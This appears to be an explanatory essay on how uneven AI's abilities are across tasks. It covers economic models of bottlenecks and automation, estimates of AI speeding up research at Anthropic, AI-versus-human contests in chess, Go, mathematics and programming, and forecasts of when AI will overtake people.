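Dividing the work by skill brings a gain only because the AI's lead is larger in some tasks than in others. If the AI could do either 100 proofs or 100 reviews in an hour, a review would take as long as a proof for the AI, as it does for the mathematician, and it would make no difference who did which. The same is true of a uniform lead of any size.

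The argument also holds only if AI capacity is scarce. If the employer can rent another AI system at any time, using AI for a review takes six minutes of computing and doesn't reduce the number of proofs produced. At $20 an hour, that computing costs $2, so nobody would pay the mathematician more than $2 for an hour spent on one review. If AI cost $1,000 an hour, the limit would be $100. The mathematician's comparative advantage is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether reviewing pays a living wage.

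The example assumes that people and the AI review equally well. If people's reviews are better, as the Michigan students' were on argument and interpretation, employers may pay more for them than for the AI's.

### When users can't see the weak spots

Dividing the work like this also requires knowing what AI is good at. University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans points out in *How can we tell good AI from bad?*, a *Financial Times* column in *The Straits Times*, that every technology is good at some things and bad at others, but with AI "we don't know which is which".

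Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, turns this into mathematics. Tasks lie along a line, and the AI knows the correct answers at points scattered randomly along it. Between two known points it estimates. For a task at distance a from the known point on one side and b from the one on the other, the expected squared error is

error = a × b / (a + b)

The error is zero at a known point, largest in the middle of a gap, and averages one sixth of the gap's length across the gap. A user gains from the AI when the error is small enough for the stakes. But users can't see where the known points are, so they have to decide based on an average.

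The simple average of the gaps between known points is too optimistic, because longer gaps contain more tasks. Gans illustrates this with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. A walker who tolerates an average of 6 should stay off, even though the 5-metre average makes the bridge look fine. In the full model, where known points are scattered at random, the gap around a typical task is twice as long as the average gap.

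In this model, making the AI bigger helps by adding known points. With twice as many pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres and the walker's average falls to 3.4 metres, so it now makes sense to cross. The walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer spans, which may be why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores rise. The alternative is to make the spans visible, so that the walker can use the short ones and find another way across the rest, even on a bridge too dangerous to cross blind.

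The figures 5 and 6.8 differ because the engineer counts spans and the walker counts steps. A benchmark made of questions that users really ask would count steps and give the right average. Real benchmarks probably overstate AI's ability for a different reason, which is that their designers favour work that is easy to check. Gans's conclusion that bigger models stay just as uneven depends on new knowledge being added at random, but companies choose what to train their models on. They could aim at the longest gaps if they knew where those were.

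Specialisation makes the problem worse because AI's breadth is most useful to people outside their own field, where they are least able to recognise a bad answer. A cardiologist may notice that a model is wrong about heart failure but not that it is wrong about inheritance tax. The consultants in the 2023 experiment had trouble even with a task from their own profession. In a paper described by The Straits Times, Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu call work that AI can do easily but people can't easily check the "runaway risk zone".

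### The part that doesn't get faster

The example of the mathematician treated proofs and reviews as separate products. If nobody can use a proof until someone has reviewed it, the AI working alone spends about 90% of its time reviewing and finishes nine proofs an hour instead of 100. If only the mathematician can review, the pair finishes one proof an hour.

Reviewing is then a bottleneck task, a step that nobody can skip or replace and that limits the whole job. Consider a ten-hour job in which AI does eight hours of the work 100 times faster and leaves the other two hours unchanged. The eight hours shrink to about five minutes, and the job takes 2.08 hours, which is 4.8 times faster. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s,

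overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The table gives the overall speed-up for different values of p and s.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI instant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Once AI is 100 times faster at 80% of a job, making that part instant hardly speeds up the whole job, but extending the same advantage to 95% of the job more than triples the overall speedup. A smaller advantage across the whole job can therefore save more time than a much larger one on part of it. An AI that was only ten times faster at every part would speed up the job tenfold, about twice as much as one that was 100 times faster at 80% of it.

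Quality can have bottlenecks as well. The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, describes products that are worth something only if every step succeeds, so the steps' chances of success multiply. If nine steps each succeed 99% of the time and a tenth succeeds half the time, the whole succeeds 46% of the time. Raising the nine good steps to 99.9% brings that to 50%, while raising the weak step to 60% brings it to 55%.

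Kremer's model suggests a better outcome for people than the $2 review does. Suppose a product needs all ten of its steps to succeed, and a person does one while AI does the other nine. If each of AI's steps succeeds 90% of the time, raising the person's success rate by one point raises the whole product's by 0.39 points. If AI's steps succeed 99% of the time, the same improvement adds 0.91 points. The person's skill therefore becomes more valuable as AI improves, provided that AI can't do the person's step itself.

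Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applies the idea to whole economies in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), the Chinese translation of a *Journal of Economic Perspectives* article. He compares an economy to a chain whose weak links are the tasks that people still do. People improve slowly and machines improve quickly, so the weak links hold back growth even when AI is excellent at everything else. Jones thinks this will delay AI's effects without preventing them. American output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and he thinks growth could exceed 5% if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) is based on the same idea, and its subtitle refers to weak links taming a "growth explosion". Jones has been a paid employee of Anthropic since the end of June 2026, though the company first approached him after he had finished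 the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* article.

How much a bottleneck matters depends on whether people can work around it. A firm may be able to drop a slow step, or make up for it by doing much more of the work that has become cheap. Amdahl's law and the analogy of a chain leave out both options.

### Testing the arithmetic on AI research

AI research is a useful test because Anthropic has published figures for parts of the work and METR has estimated the effect on the whole. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic also estimated, from ratings by its models, that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The gap between these figures suggests that people were still directing most of the work for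 which Claude wrote the code.

According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Lorica reports that estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses redactions by Anthropic that make the findings hard for outsiders to check.

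Amdahl's law predicts that researchers will work twice as fast if coding takes half of their time and AI makes it instant. But the strict version of the law can't be right here. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR points out that if code and other work were needed in fixed proportions, and coding used to take half the time, researchers could never have used more than twice as much code. They must have found uses for the rest, perhaps by running experiments that weren't worth the effort before.

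Kwa uses a formula that allows for some substitution:

research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

Eight times as much code with no change in other work gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research per person. Kwa varied how well code substitutes for other work, from poorly to very well, and the estimate stayed between about 2.6 and 3.1. The quality of the code affects the estimate more. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If AI writes nearly twice as many lines to do the same thing, as an earlier METR experiment loosely suggested, Kwa's estimate falls to about two. Researchers may also write barely useful code because it is easy or fun. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the modelling.

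More research per person still doesn't speed up progress by the same factor, because researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Kwa borrows another formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, 2.8 times the labour gives about 1.8 times the progress. An eightfold increase in code therefore yields slightly less than twice the progress, close to what METR estimated four months later.

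The match may be partly luck. According to Anthropic's filing, code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. By the same two formulas, that gives 6.7 times the research per person and 2.8 times the progress, near the top of METR's range. Either the extra code is worth much less than the earlier code or its effects haven't appeared in the models yet.

Employees' own estimates are even more inflated. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Even with fixed compute, twelvefold labour would mean almost fourfold progress. Some of the difference may be delay, since the model was new, but people also judge their own productivity poorly. Kwa recalls METR's 2025 experiment in which programmers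 believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. The gains METR measured came mainly from AI assisting people. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The need for people to make those contributions may limit overall progress.

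### AI's share of the speed-up

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI and is confident that the growth of training compute didn't cause it. But Anthropic also uses compute for experiments to decide how to train the final model. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that faster researchers would have given the company a strong reason to buy more compute for these experiments. Allowing for this cuts AI's share to less than half.

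Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace of progress takes about 3.5 times as much research labour if compute for experiments stays fixed, but only twice as much if that compute also doubles.

Naam reports a related finding by the economists Imas and Luis Garicano that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis doesn't establish how much of the gain came from AI. Naam also thinks much of Anthropic's visible acceleration came from catching up with its competitors, which would fit METR's lower figure of 1.4 when it included the competitors' models.

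These explanations overlap, since a company that buys computers to keep its AI-assisted researchers busy is spending more because of AI. When two inputs multiply each other, there is no single correct way to divide the credit, but the division affects whether Anthropic has reached the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its safety policy. To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, and the increase must be plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to compute or other inputs. Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, believes the company already has. Tadepalli's accounting makes the second condition harder to satisfy.

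Bottlenecks also affect whether the acceleration can sustain itself. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes AI taking on a larger share of research tasks from AI doing its existing share with less computing. Neither can make up for the other, just as faster proving couldn't make up for slow reviewing. With human labour and compute held fixed, progress became self-sustaining in 49% of the simulations, so the model gives almost no guidance either way. Wu's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) estimates that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it seems to be strengthening.

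Wu also allows that AI may get better at the benchmarks used in AI research without getting better at most other valuable work. METR's doubling could be an example of this. Lorica notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the estimate may not apply to messier work. If it doesn't, AI is speeding up its own progress mostly where it was already strong, which would make its lead over people more uneven.

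## What does the picture of a race between AI and people get right and wrong?

People often describe AI's progress as a race, in which AI closes in on humans in one field and passes them in another. This picture assumes that there is one course and one clock, that the runners don't help each other, that the finish line stays where it is, and that one runner overtakes another at some moment. Most of these assumptions don't hold for Anthropic's researchers, who use Claude to build better versions of Claude. But people and machines have also competed in contests much like races, the oldest of which are board games.

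### Chess, Go and the moment of overtaking

Chess fits the picture well. Both sides follow the same rules, nobody disputes who won, and a single measure, the Elo rating, goes up after wins and down after losses. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then

A's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Players with equal ratings each expect half the points, and a player rated 400 points below an opponent expects about 9%.

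Even in chess, the date when machines overtook people depends on the measure. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) points out that winning one match doesn't show that Deep Blue was stronger overall. No program had a higher rating than the best human until 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 and Kasparov stood at 2851. At those ratings, Kasparov could still have expected 43% of the points against Rybka. By 2020 the best program was rated 3558, and Magnus Carlsen could have expected about 2% of the points against it even at his peak of 2882, the highest rating any person had reached. These figures are rough, because programs and people are rated on separate lists, but machines seem to have gone from winning a close match to being nearly unbeatable in about two decades.

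Short matches are weak evidence of who is better because the weaker player often wins them. Someone who wins 40% of games against a stronger opponent will win a best-of-three match about 35% of the time. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the top-ranked Go player, Ke Jie, in a three-game match in May 2017.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) therefore also considers a version of AlphaGo from October 2017, which won 89 of 100 games against the May version. If the May version would have beaten Ke in more than 11% of games, the October version should beat him in more than half, because its odds of 89 to 11 against the May version offset the May version's odds of 11 to 89 against Ke. This assumes that skill can be measured on a single scale, so that results against one opponent predict results against another. The assumption works well enough in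 chess and Go but is much less safe for a whole profession.

### The mathematical olympiad and its rules

In school mathematics, people and AI systems attempted the same problems under different conditions, which caused most of the argument. The International Mathematical Olympiad gives contestants under 20 nine hours over two days to solve six problems. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their models had each solved five, scoring 35 of 42 points, exactly the threshold for a gold medal. Five students scored a perfect 42.

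Google's announcement, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025), described the result as official. According to *IMO 2025* (2025), a personal blog post, any claim of official grading was a misrepresentation at best, because consulting a few individual graders is very different from submitting work through the contest's own channels. The olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they used and whether people had helped.

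The mathematician Emily Riehl raised another problem in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*. Models often write many solutions, grade them, and submit only the strongest, a strategy called "best-of-n". Riehl compared this to several students working separately and then meeting to choose one answer. If each of ten students independently has a 20% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. But the group scores 89% only if it can recognise the right solution. If it picks at random, its chance is still 20%, so a system that does well with best-of-n must also be good at checking solutions.

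Whether the strategy is unfair depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company that needs a problem solved doesn't care how many drafts the system threw away, as long as the cost is reasonable. But for someone who wants to know whether a model reasons better than a student, the extra drafts make the comparison unfair.

The organisers had tightened the rules for AI entries by 2026, when the contest was in Shanghai. Companies received the problems only after the students had finished, had to submit within a time limit, and could not let people intervene, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Models from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, got full marks from the official graders, as did seven of the 666 students.

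Deedy Das, an investor, reported perfect scores for four more models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026), Das ran that test privately and AI agents based on Claude marked the answers, yet much of the press treated all six scores as equivalent.

AI tied with the best students at the maximum score on the olympiad, so the exam can't measure any ability beyond that level. AI solved four problems in 2024, five in 2025 and six in 2026, but these counts are a poor measure of how fast it improved, because the exam's difficulty and mix of topics change from year to year and because Google's system took two to three days in 2024. By late 2026 the olympiad was no longer informative about the best models, which were settling open research problems.

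### The programming finals

Programming contests are a better test because the organisers can set problems that nobody is likely to finish. AtCoder, a Japanese contest platform, invites a dozen of the world's best competitive programmers to its World Tour Finals each year. In the heuristic division, contestants write a program that finds the best answer it can to a problem too complex to solve exactly. In the algorithm division, they write programs that must find exact solutions quickly.

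In 2025 OpenAI entered a model in the heuristic division. The model led for most of the ten hours, but a Polish programmer, Przemysław Dębiak, overtook it and won by about 9.5% (Tom's Hardware, *Human programmer beats OpenAI's custom AI in 10-hour marathon*, 2025). OpenAI's models weren't good enough that year to compete in the algorithm division.

That December ALE-Agent, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI, beat 804 people in a shorter AtCoder contest, using about $1,300 of computing. The task was to plan production in a factory where machines build other machines, and the agent found a method that the problem's designers had not foreseen. But as with Deep Blue, winning once did not make the agent the strongest player. Its rating over several contests was equal only to 66th place among active users, and it had finished between 8th and 53rd in earlier ones, according to CNews' *ИИ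 впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026).

At the July 2026 finals, OpenAI's system won easily, although the organisers had chosen a heuristic problem intended to help people, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score. The next day the system solved all five algorithm problems in seven hours, including two that none of the 12 finalists solved.

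The size of that win depends on how the problems were scored. OpenAI's system scored 8,300 and the runner-up 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder* (2026). The official rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* gave 900 points each for the two easiest problems, 1,500 for the third and 2,500 each for the other two, so the system must have solved all five and the runner-up three. OpenAI's lead was nearly two to one in points but five to three in problems. Another scoring rule might have made the margin look different, but the system would still have won under any rule that rewards correct solutions.

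Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, anyone, human or AI, could resubmit without penalty after a five-minute wait, and only the last working submission counted in the final tests. In the algorithm division, each wrong answer added five minutes to a contestant's time, which mattered only for breaking ties. The main difference was that the AI could use more computing between submissions. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described the system as a model with a small amount of software to scale up its computing during the contest. Human finalists could not add thinking capacity during the seven hours, and the rules did not penalize the AI's extra computing.

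### From beginner to champion

Contests show when AI passed the best people. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and future of AI, also asked how long AI took to progress from a beginner's level to that point. Its 2020 studies used different starting and finishing points for each task.

| Task | Range of human skill | Period | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Beginner to above the best human rating | 1957–2006 | About 49 |
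| English draughts | Beginner to champion | About 1956–1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Beginner to best player | Before 1987–2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft, a fast-moving video game | New player to strong professional | 1998–2018 | About 21 |
| Labelling photographs | Untrained to practised person | 2012–2015 | 3 |

Estimates of how long AI took to cross the range of human ability in games run to decades, which would surprise anyone who thinks that range is so narrow that a machine crosses it almost at once. But the draughts estimate, from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), relies mostly on Wikipedia, whose accounts contain discrepancies, and the group could not confirm how well early chess programs played.

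AI crossed the human range much more quickly in labelling photographs, partly because nobody spends a lifetime practising it, so the range is narrow. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people took an informal test that allowed five guesses at each picture's label, and the middle scorer got 81% right. The practised person in the comparison, the better of two annotators who had studied the categories, got 94.9% right. If thousands of people had competed at this for a living, the best would probably have scored higher and AI would have taken longer to pass them.

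The date when AI overtook people at StarCraft depends on whether it may give commands faster than a person can. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional player Grzegorz Komincz 5–0 in December 2018, but Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, notes that AI compares less well when limited to human speed. AlphaStar also beat one strong professional rather than the world's best player, so the 21 years for StarCraft and the 49 for chess don't measure progress to the same level.

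*AI Performance on Human Tasks* began as a separate attempt to answer AI Impacts' question by measuring how long AI took to cross the range of human ability in several areas. This proved hard because some programs had only ever competed against experts, and in other tasks people and programs differed more in kind than in degree. The work became a comparison of their strengths and errors instead.

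Recent crossings of the human range look faster. At the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, OpenAI's system placed in the 49th percentile in 2024 and the 98th in 2025. A year later, another OpenAI system beat the AtCoder finalists. OpenAI's systems thus went from the middle of a field of gifted teenagers to beating some of the best programmers alive in about two years. This can't go into the table beside chess because it doesn't cover the whole range from beginner and the contests differ.

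### Runners who train together

People and AI also change each other, unlike runners in separate lanes. In both chess and Go, the human standard rose because people could learn from machines that had passed them. AI Impacts thinks the highest human chess rating is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs, because top players learn from them. Carlsen called AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, a "hero". In Go, human play began to flourish about 18 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, around the time of the release of Leela Zero, a free program that let players study the machine's reasoning move by move.

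AI learns from people too. Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes*, written after OpenAI's Astra solved ten open problems in August, argues that it is a mistake to think of AI as a replacement for a single worker. The essay compares AI to a "world-mind" that combines everyone's discoveries and takes in each scientist's new findings. This may overstate how much individual discoveries matter to a model that also learns from practice. Still, a mathematician competing with Claude is partly competing with the mathematicians whose papers Claude learned from.

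Some contests no longer separate people from AI. In ISUCON, a Japanese contest, teams have eight hours to make a slow web service run as fast as possible, and they may use any AI tools they like. whywaita (2026) explains in *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評* that the organisers used to limit the number of complications in the problem because teams would not have had time to deal with them all. For the November 2026 contest they included many more, expecting teams using AI to cope. The best team's result therefore reflects the performance of people working with AI, and it can't be compared directly with earlier results because the task was larger.

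### John Henry, a flood and a decathlon

In an American folk ballad, John Henry drills holes by hand for explosives in a railway tunnel. He races a steam drill, wins, and dies of the effort. The story suggests that a person's victory over a machine is heroic and temporary, which fits Dębiak's win in 2025 well. He had hardly slept, and a year later OpenAI's system won easily.

The ballad of John Henry leaves out the tunnel's owners, who needed holes in rock. There was only one John Henry, so a drill slightly slower than he was would still have been worth buying. Noahpinion tells of a great-uncle who could often multiply large numbers faster than someone with a pocket calculator, long after employers had stopped hiring people for that skill.

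In a 1998 article, Hans Moravec imagined human abilities as a landscape slowly being flooded by computer performance. Arithmetic and rote memory were in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Unlike a race between two runners, this picture shows AI passing people at different times in different tasks, so there is no single day on which it overtakes them at everything.

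Moravec pictured AI as a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities, with one water level, so that lower places always go under first. He put theorem proving beside chess and far below social interaction, yet language models could hold a fluent conversation years before they could prove anything that mathematicians cared about. The order also depends on what companies choose to train, which a single water level leaves out. If we judge a field's height by when AI reached it, the picture fits any order and so can't predict which field comes next.

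A decathlon is a better picture than a single race because it scores each event separately. AI might win mathematics and diagnosis while people win the choice of research problems. But the total depends on how many points each event is worth. Daley Thompson's performance at the 1984 Olympics became the outright world record only after officials adopted new scoring tables. An overall verdict on AI against people also depends on how much weight each field gets, and nobody has the authority to set those weights. The comparison also fails for bottleneck tasks. A decathlete can make up for a poor javelin throw with a good long jump, but in real work, doing well on other tasks can't make up for doing badly on a bottleneck task.

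The jagged frontier is a map of which tasks AI can do well, rather than a picture of a contest. It suits someone deciding what to hand over to AI this week, who needs to know which side of the line a task falls on but not who is winning. It shows little about how fast AI is improving. A map drawn in early 2025, with research mathematics far outside the line, would have been badly wrong by the autumn of 2026.

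### A course that moves

*The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, models a race between two kinds of invention rather than between people and machines. Tasks lie along a line from N − 1 to N. Machines can do every task up to a point I, and only people can do the tasks beyond it. People's productivity relative to machines rises along the line.

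Automation moves I to the right, so machines take over tasks that people used to do. The other kind of invention creates new tasks at the right end, moving N to the right. The line's length is always one, so the oldest tasks drop off the left end as new ones appear. In the simplest version, where the economy spends the same amount on every task and firms use machines wherever they can, workers' share of national income is N − I. The positions below are made up.

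| Stage | Existing tasks | Machines do | People do | Workers' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 9.0 to 10.0 | 9.0 to 9.4 | 9.4 to 10.0 | 60% |
| After automation | 9.0 to 10.0 | 9.0 to 9.6 | 9.6 to 10.0 | 40% |
| After new tasks appear | 9.2 to 10.2 | 9.2 to 9.6 | 9.6 to 10.2 | 60% |

Machines have permanently taken the tasks numbered between 9.4 and 9.6, yet workers end up with the same share as before. Someone tracking only the original tasks would see workers steadily losing them to machines.

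Automation displaces workers from some tasks, which lowers demand for labour, but it also makes production cheaper, which raises demand for the tasks people still do. Wages can therefore rise or fall, but the share of income going to workers falls unless new tasks appear. Under some conditions the process corrects itself. When automation outpaces the creation of new tasks, labour becomes cheaper compared with machines, so firms gain less from automating further and more from creating new tasks for people. If machines are cheap enough in the long run, however, firms eventually automate every task.

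The model's assumption that people have the advantage in new tasks is its weak point when applied to AI. AI has already created some new tasks, such as steering Claude towards a proof or checking that a formal statement means what mathematicians intended. People do these better for now. But if AI learns each new task about as quickly as firms invent it, the limit of automation, I, moves as fast as the newest task, N, and may catch up with it. The model also assumes that machines take over tasks in order from one end, whereas AI takes them over unevenly and could do research-level calculations before it could reliably read a clock.

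### Crashing waves or rising tides

If AI overtook people at a single moment, it would go quickly from failing at a task to succeeding at it. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI progress at work follows this pattern. In a crashing wave, AI almost always fails at tasks of a certain length until a new model almost always succeeds. In a rising tide, success rates improve gradually on short and long tasks alike.

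A team at MIT took more than 6,000 tasks from the American occupational database O\*NET and had 41 language models attempt realistic examples of them. People with experience of the work rated the results from 1 to 9. A score of 7 meant that a manager would accept the result without edits, 8 that it matched an average worker's, and 9 that it was better. Across all the models, 60% of the results scored at least 7, 50% at least 8, and 27% scored 9. On this evidence, AI did not overtake the average worker on any particular day. It did better on about a quarter of the attempts and worse on about half, and both proportions were changing.

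The results of Mertens and colleagues looked like a tide, with newer models improving by about the same amount on short and long tasks. For tasks of about an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Success rates were only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks ten times as long. The same method applied to METR's data gives a decline four times as steep. Errors in the recorded task lengths could have made Mertens and colleagues' decline look shallower, but they found that the typical error would have to be more than fivefold to explain the difference. They think a likelier cause is that METR's tasks have definite right answers and most office work doesn't.

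The study's design may also explain some of this. Every prompt contained all the information the model needed, and the models could write at most 700 words. Much of the difficulty of a two-day job lies in finding things out, opening the right files and going back to colleagues. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that they had to leave such work out, so what remained of a long job may have been a fairly short piece of writing. They also kept only tasks where GPT-4 predicted that a language model would save at least 10% of the time, so the study provides little evidence about AI's weakest areas.

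Within those limits, success rates were fairly similar across fields, ranging from 50% in law to 69% in the text-based parts of installation and repair work. They rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, so that gap equals about two years of progress. The legal figure comes from only 600 ratings.

A popular measure of AI progress, how quickly the length of task it can complete doubles, is also misleading when length has little effect on success. Mertens and colleagues calculate that this length doubled every 2.7 months, faster than on METR's software tasks. But length mattered so little in their data that a rise of only about two percentage points in the success rate counts as a doubling, so they prefer to report the change in success rates.

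The AtCoder finals looked much more like a wave. Minaiev said that six months earlier OpenAI's system could not have solved most of the 2026 problems. A program either passes the tests or fails them, so gradual improvements can go unseen and then show up all at once. Progress is easier to see in open-ended office work, where a slightly better model writes a slightly better memo.

### When to think of it as a race

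The picture of a race works for a single well-defined task with a fixed measure. It made sense to ask when AI would beat the best people at AtCoder, and observers could check the answer, which was July 2026. Similar questions make sense for diagnosis from a case file or for physics calculations, if the people, time and tools are stated with the result.

The picture of a race misleads when people treat a contest result as representative of a whole profession. According to Dębiak, AtCoder's algorithm problems require a lot of thought and relatively little code. A software engineer also has to deal with unclear requests, old code and colleagues. Three months after the finals, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks.

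The picture of a race doesn't fit joint work, such as Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, because the person and the AI aren't competing. It also doesn't fit fields where the goal changes, because there is no fixed finish line. This may happen in mathematics if people value understanding over new theorems. The organisers of the ISUCON contest set a harder target as soon as they expected teams to use AI.

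## Will the weak areas catch up, and what does that mean for forecasts?

A forecast that AI will overtake people can give a date for most tasks or a date for all of them. The more uneven AI's abilities are, the further apart those dates can be, because the date for all tasks depends on the one where AI takes longest to overtake people. Unevenness also affects how forecasters read the same evidence. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey (2026) notes that some people judge AI by its best work and others by its worst, so they disagree about how capable it is and how fast it is improving.

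### Most tasks or all tasks

Suppose a job has 20 tasks, and AI has a 90% chance of overtaking people at each one by 2030. AI would then be very likely to lead on most of them. If progress on each task is independent, the chance of AI leading on all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the tasks all depend on one underlying ability, so that AI overtakes people at all of them or none, the chance is 90%. A forecast for the whole job therefore depends heavily on whether skill at mathematics and coding carries over to other work.

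*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues, reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the full automation of all occupations, the 50% date was 2116. Both questions were about what machines could do, not whether firms would use them, so slow adoption doesn't explain the 69-year gap.

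Taken literally, the answers conflict. An occupation is a set of tasks, so machines that outdo people at every task could also do every job. But the questions about occupations first asked people to consider particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who reads "every task" may picture typical tasks, while someone thinking about the last job to be automated pictures the hardest tasks. If so, the two answers are roughly dates for when most work will be automated and when the last of it will be.

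These dates are outdated because the researchers answered almost a year before the first reasoning models appeared. Their forecasts were already unstable. The date for every task was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, and the date for all occupations was 48 years earlier. The forecasts that drew the most attention in 2026 came from small teams that publish their reasoning and revise it every few months.

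### AI 2027 and its revisions

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, released AI 2027, a scenario in which AI overtakes people in one field after another. AI first becomes a superhuman coder, which speeds up AI research until AI is also a superhuman researcher. It then builds systems that outdo people at nearly everything. In one contributor's summary, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

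The group has since moved its dates in both directions.

| Forecast from | Full automation of coding | Later milestones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 2027 | Superintelligence by early 2028 |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo) | Superintelligence around 2034 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) | Even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
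| November 2026 | – | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027; 35–65% chance before 2028 of AI that can automate all white-collar work |

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains the December delay. The forecasters had moved full coding automation back by three to five years, largely because they now expected AI to speed up research less before it took over coding completely. Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, said that many others had also pushed their dates back over the previous year as they realised how uneven AI's performance was, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian.

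Kokotajlo's date moved earlier again in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published by August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) judged that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the pace in AI 2027. They were still very uncertain about the dates. Lifland thought there was a 10% chance of fully automated coding by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

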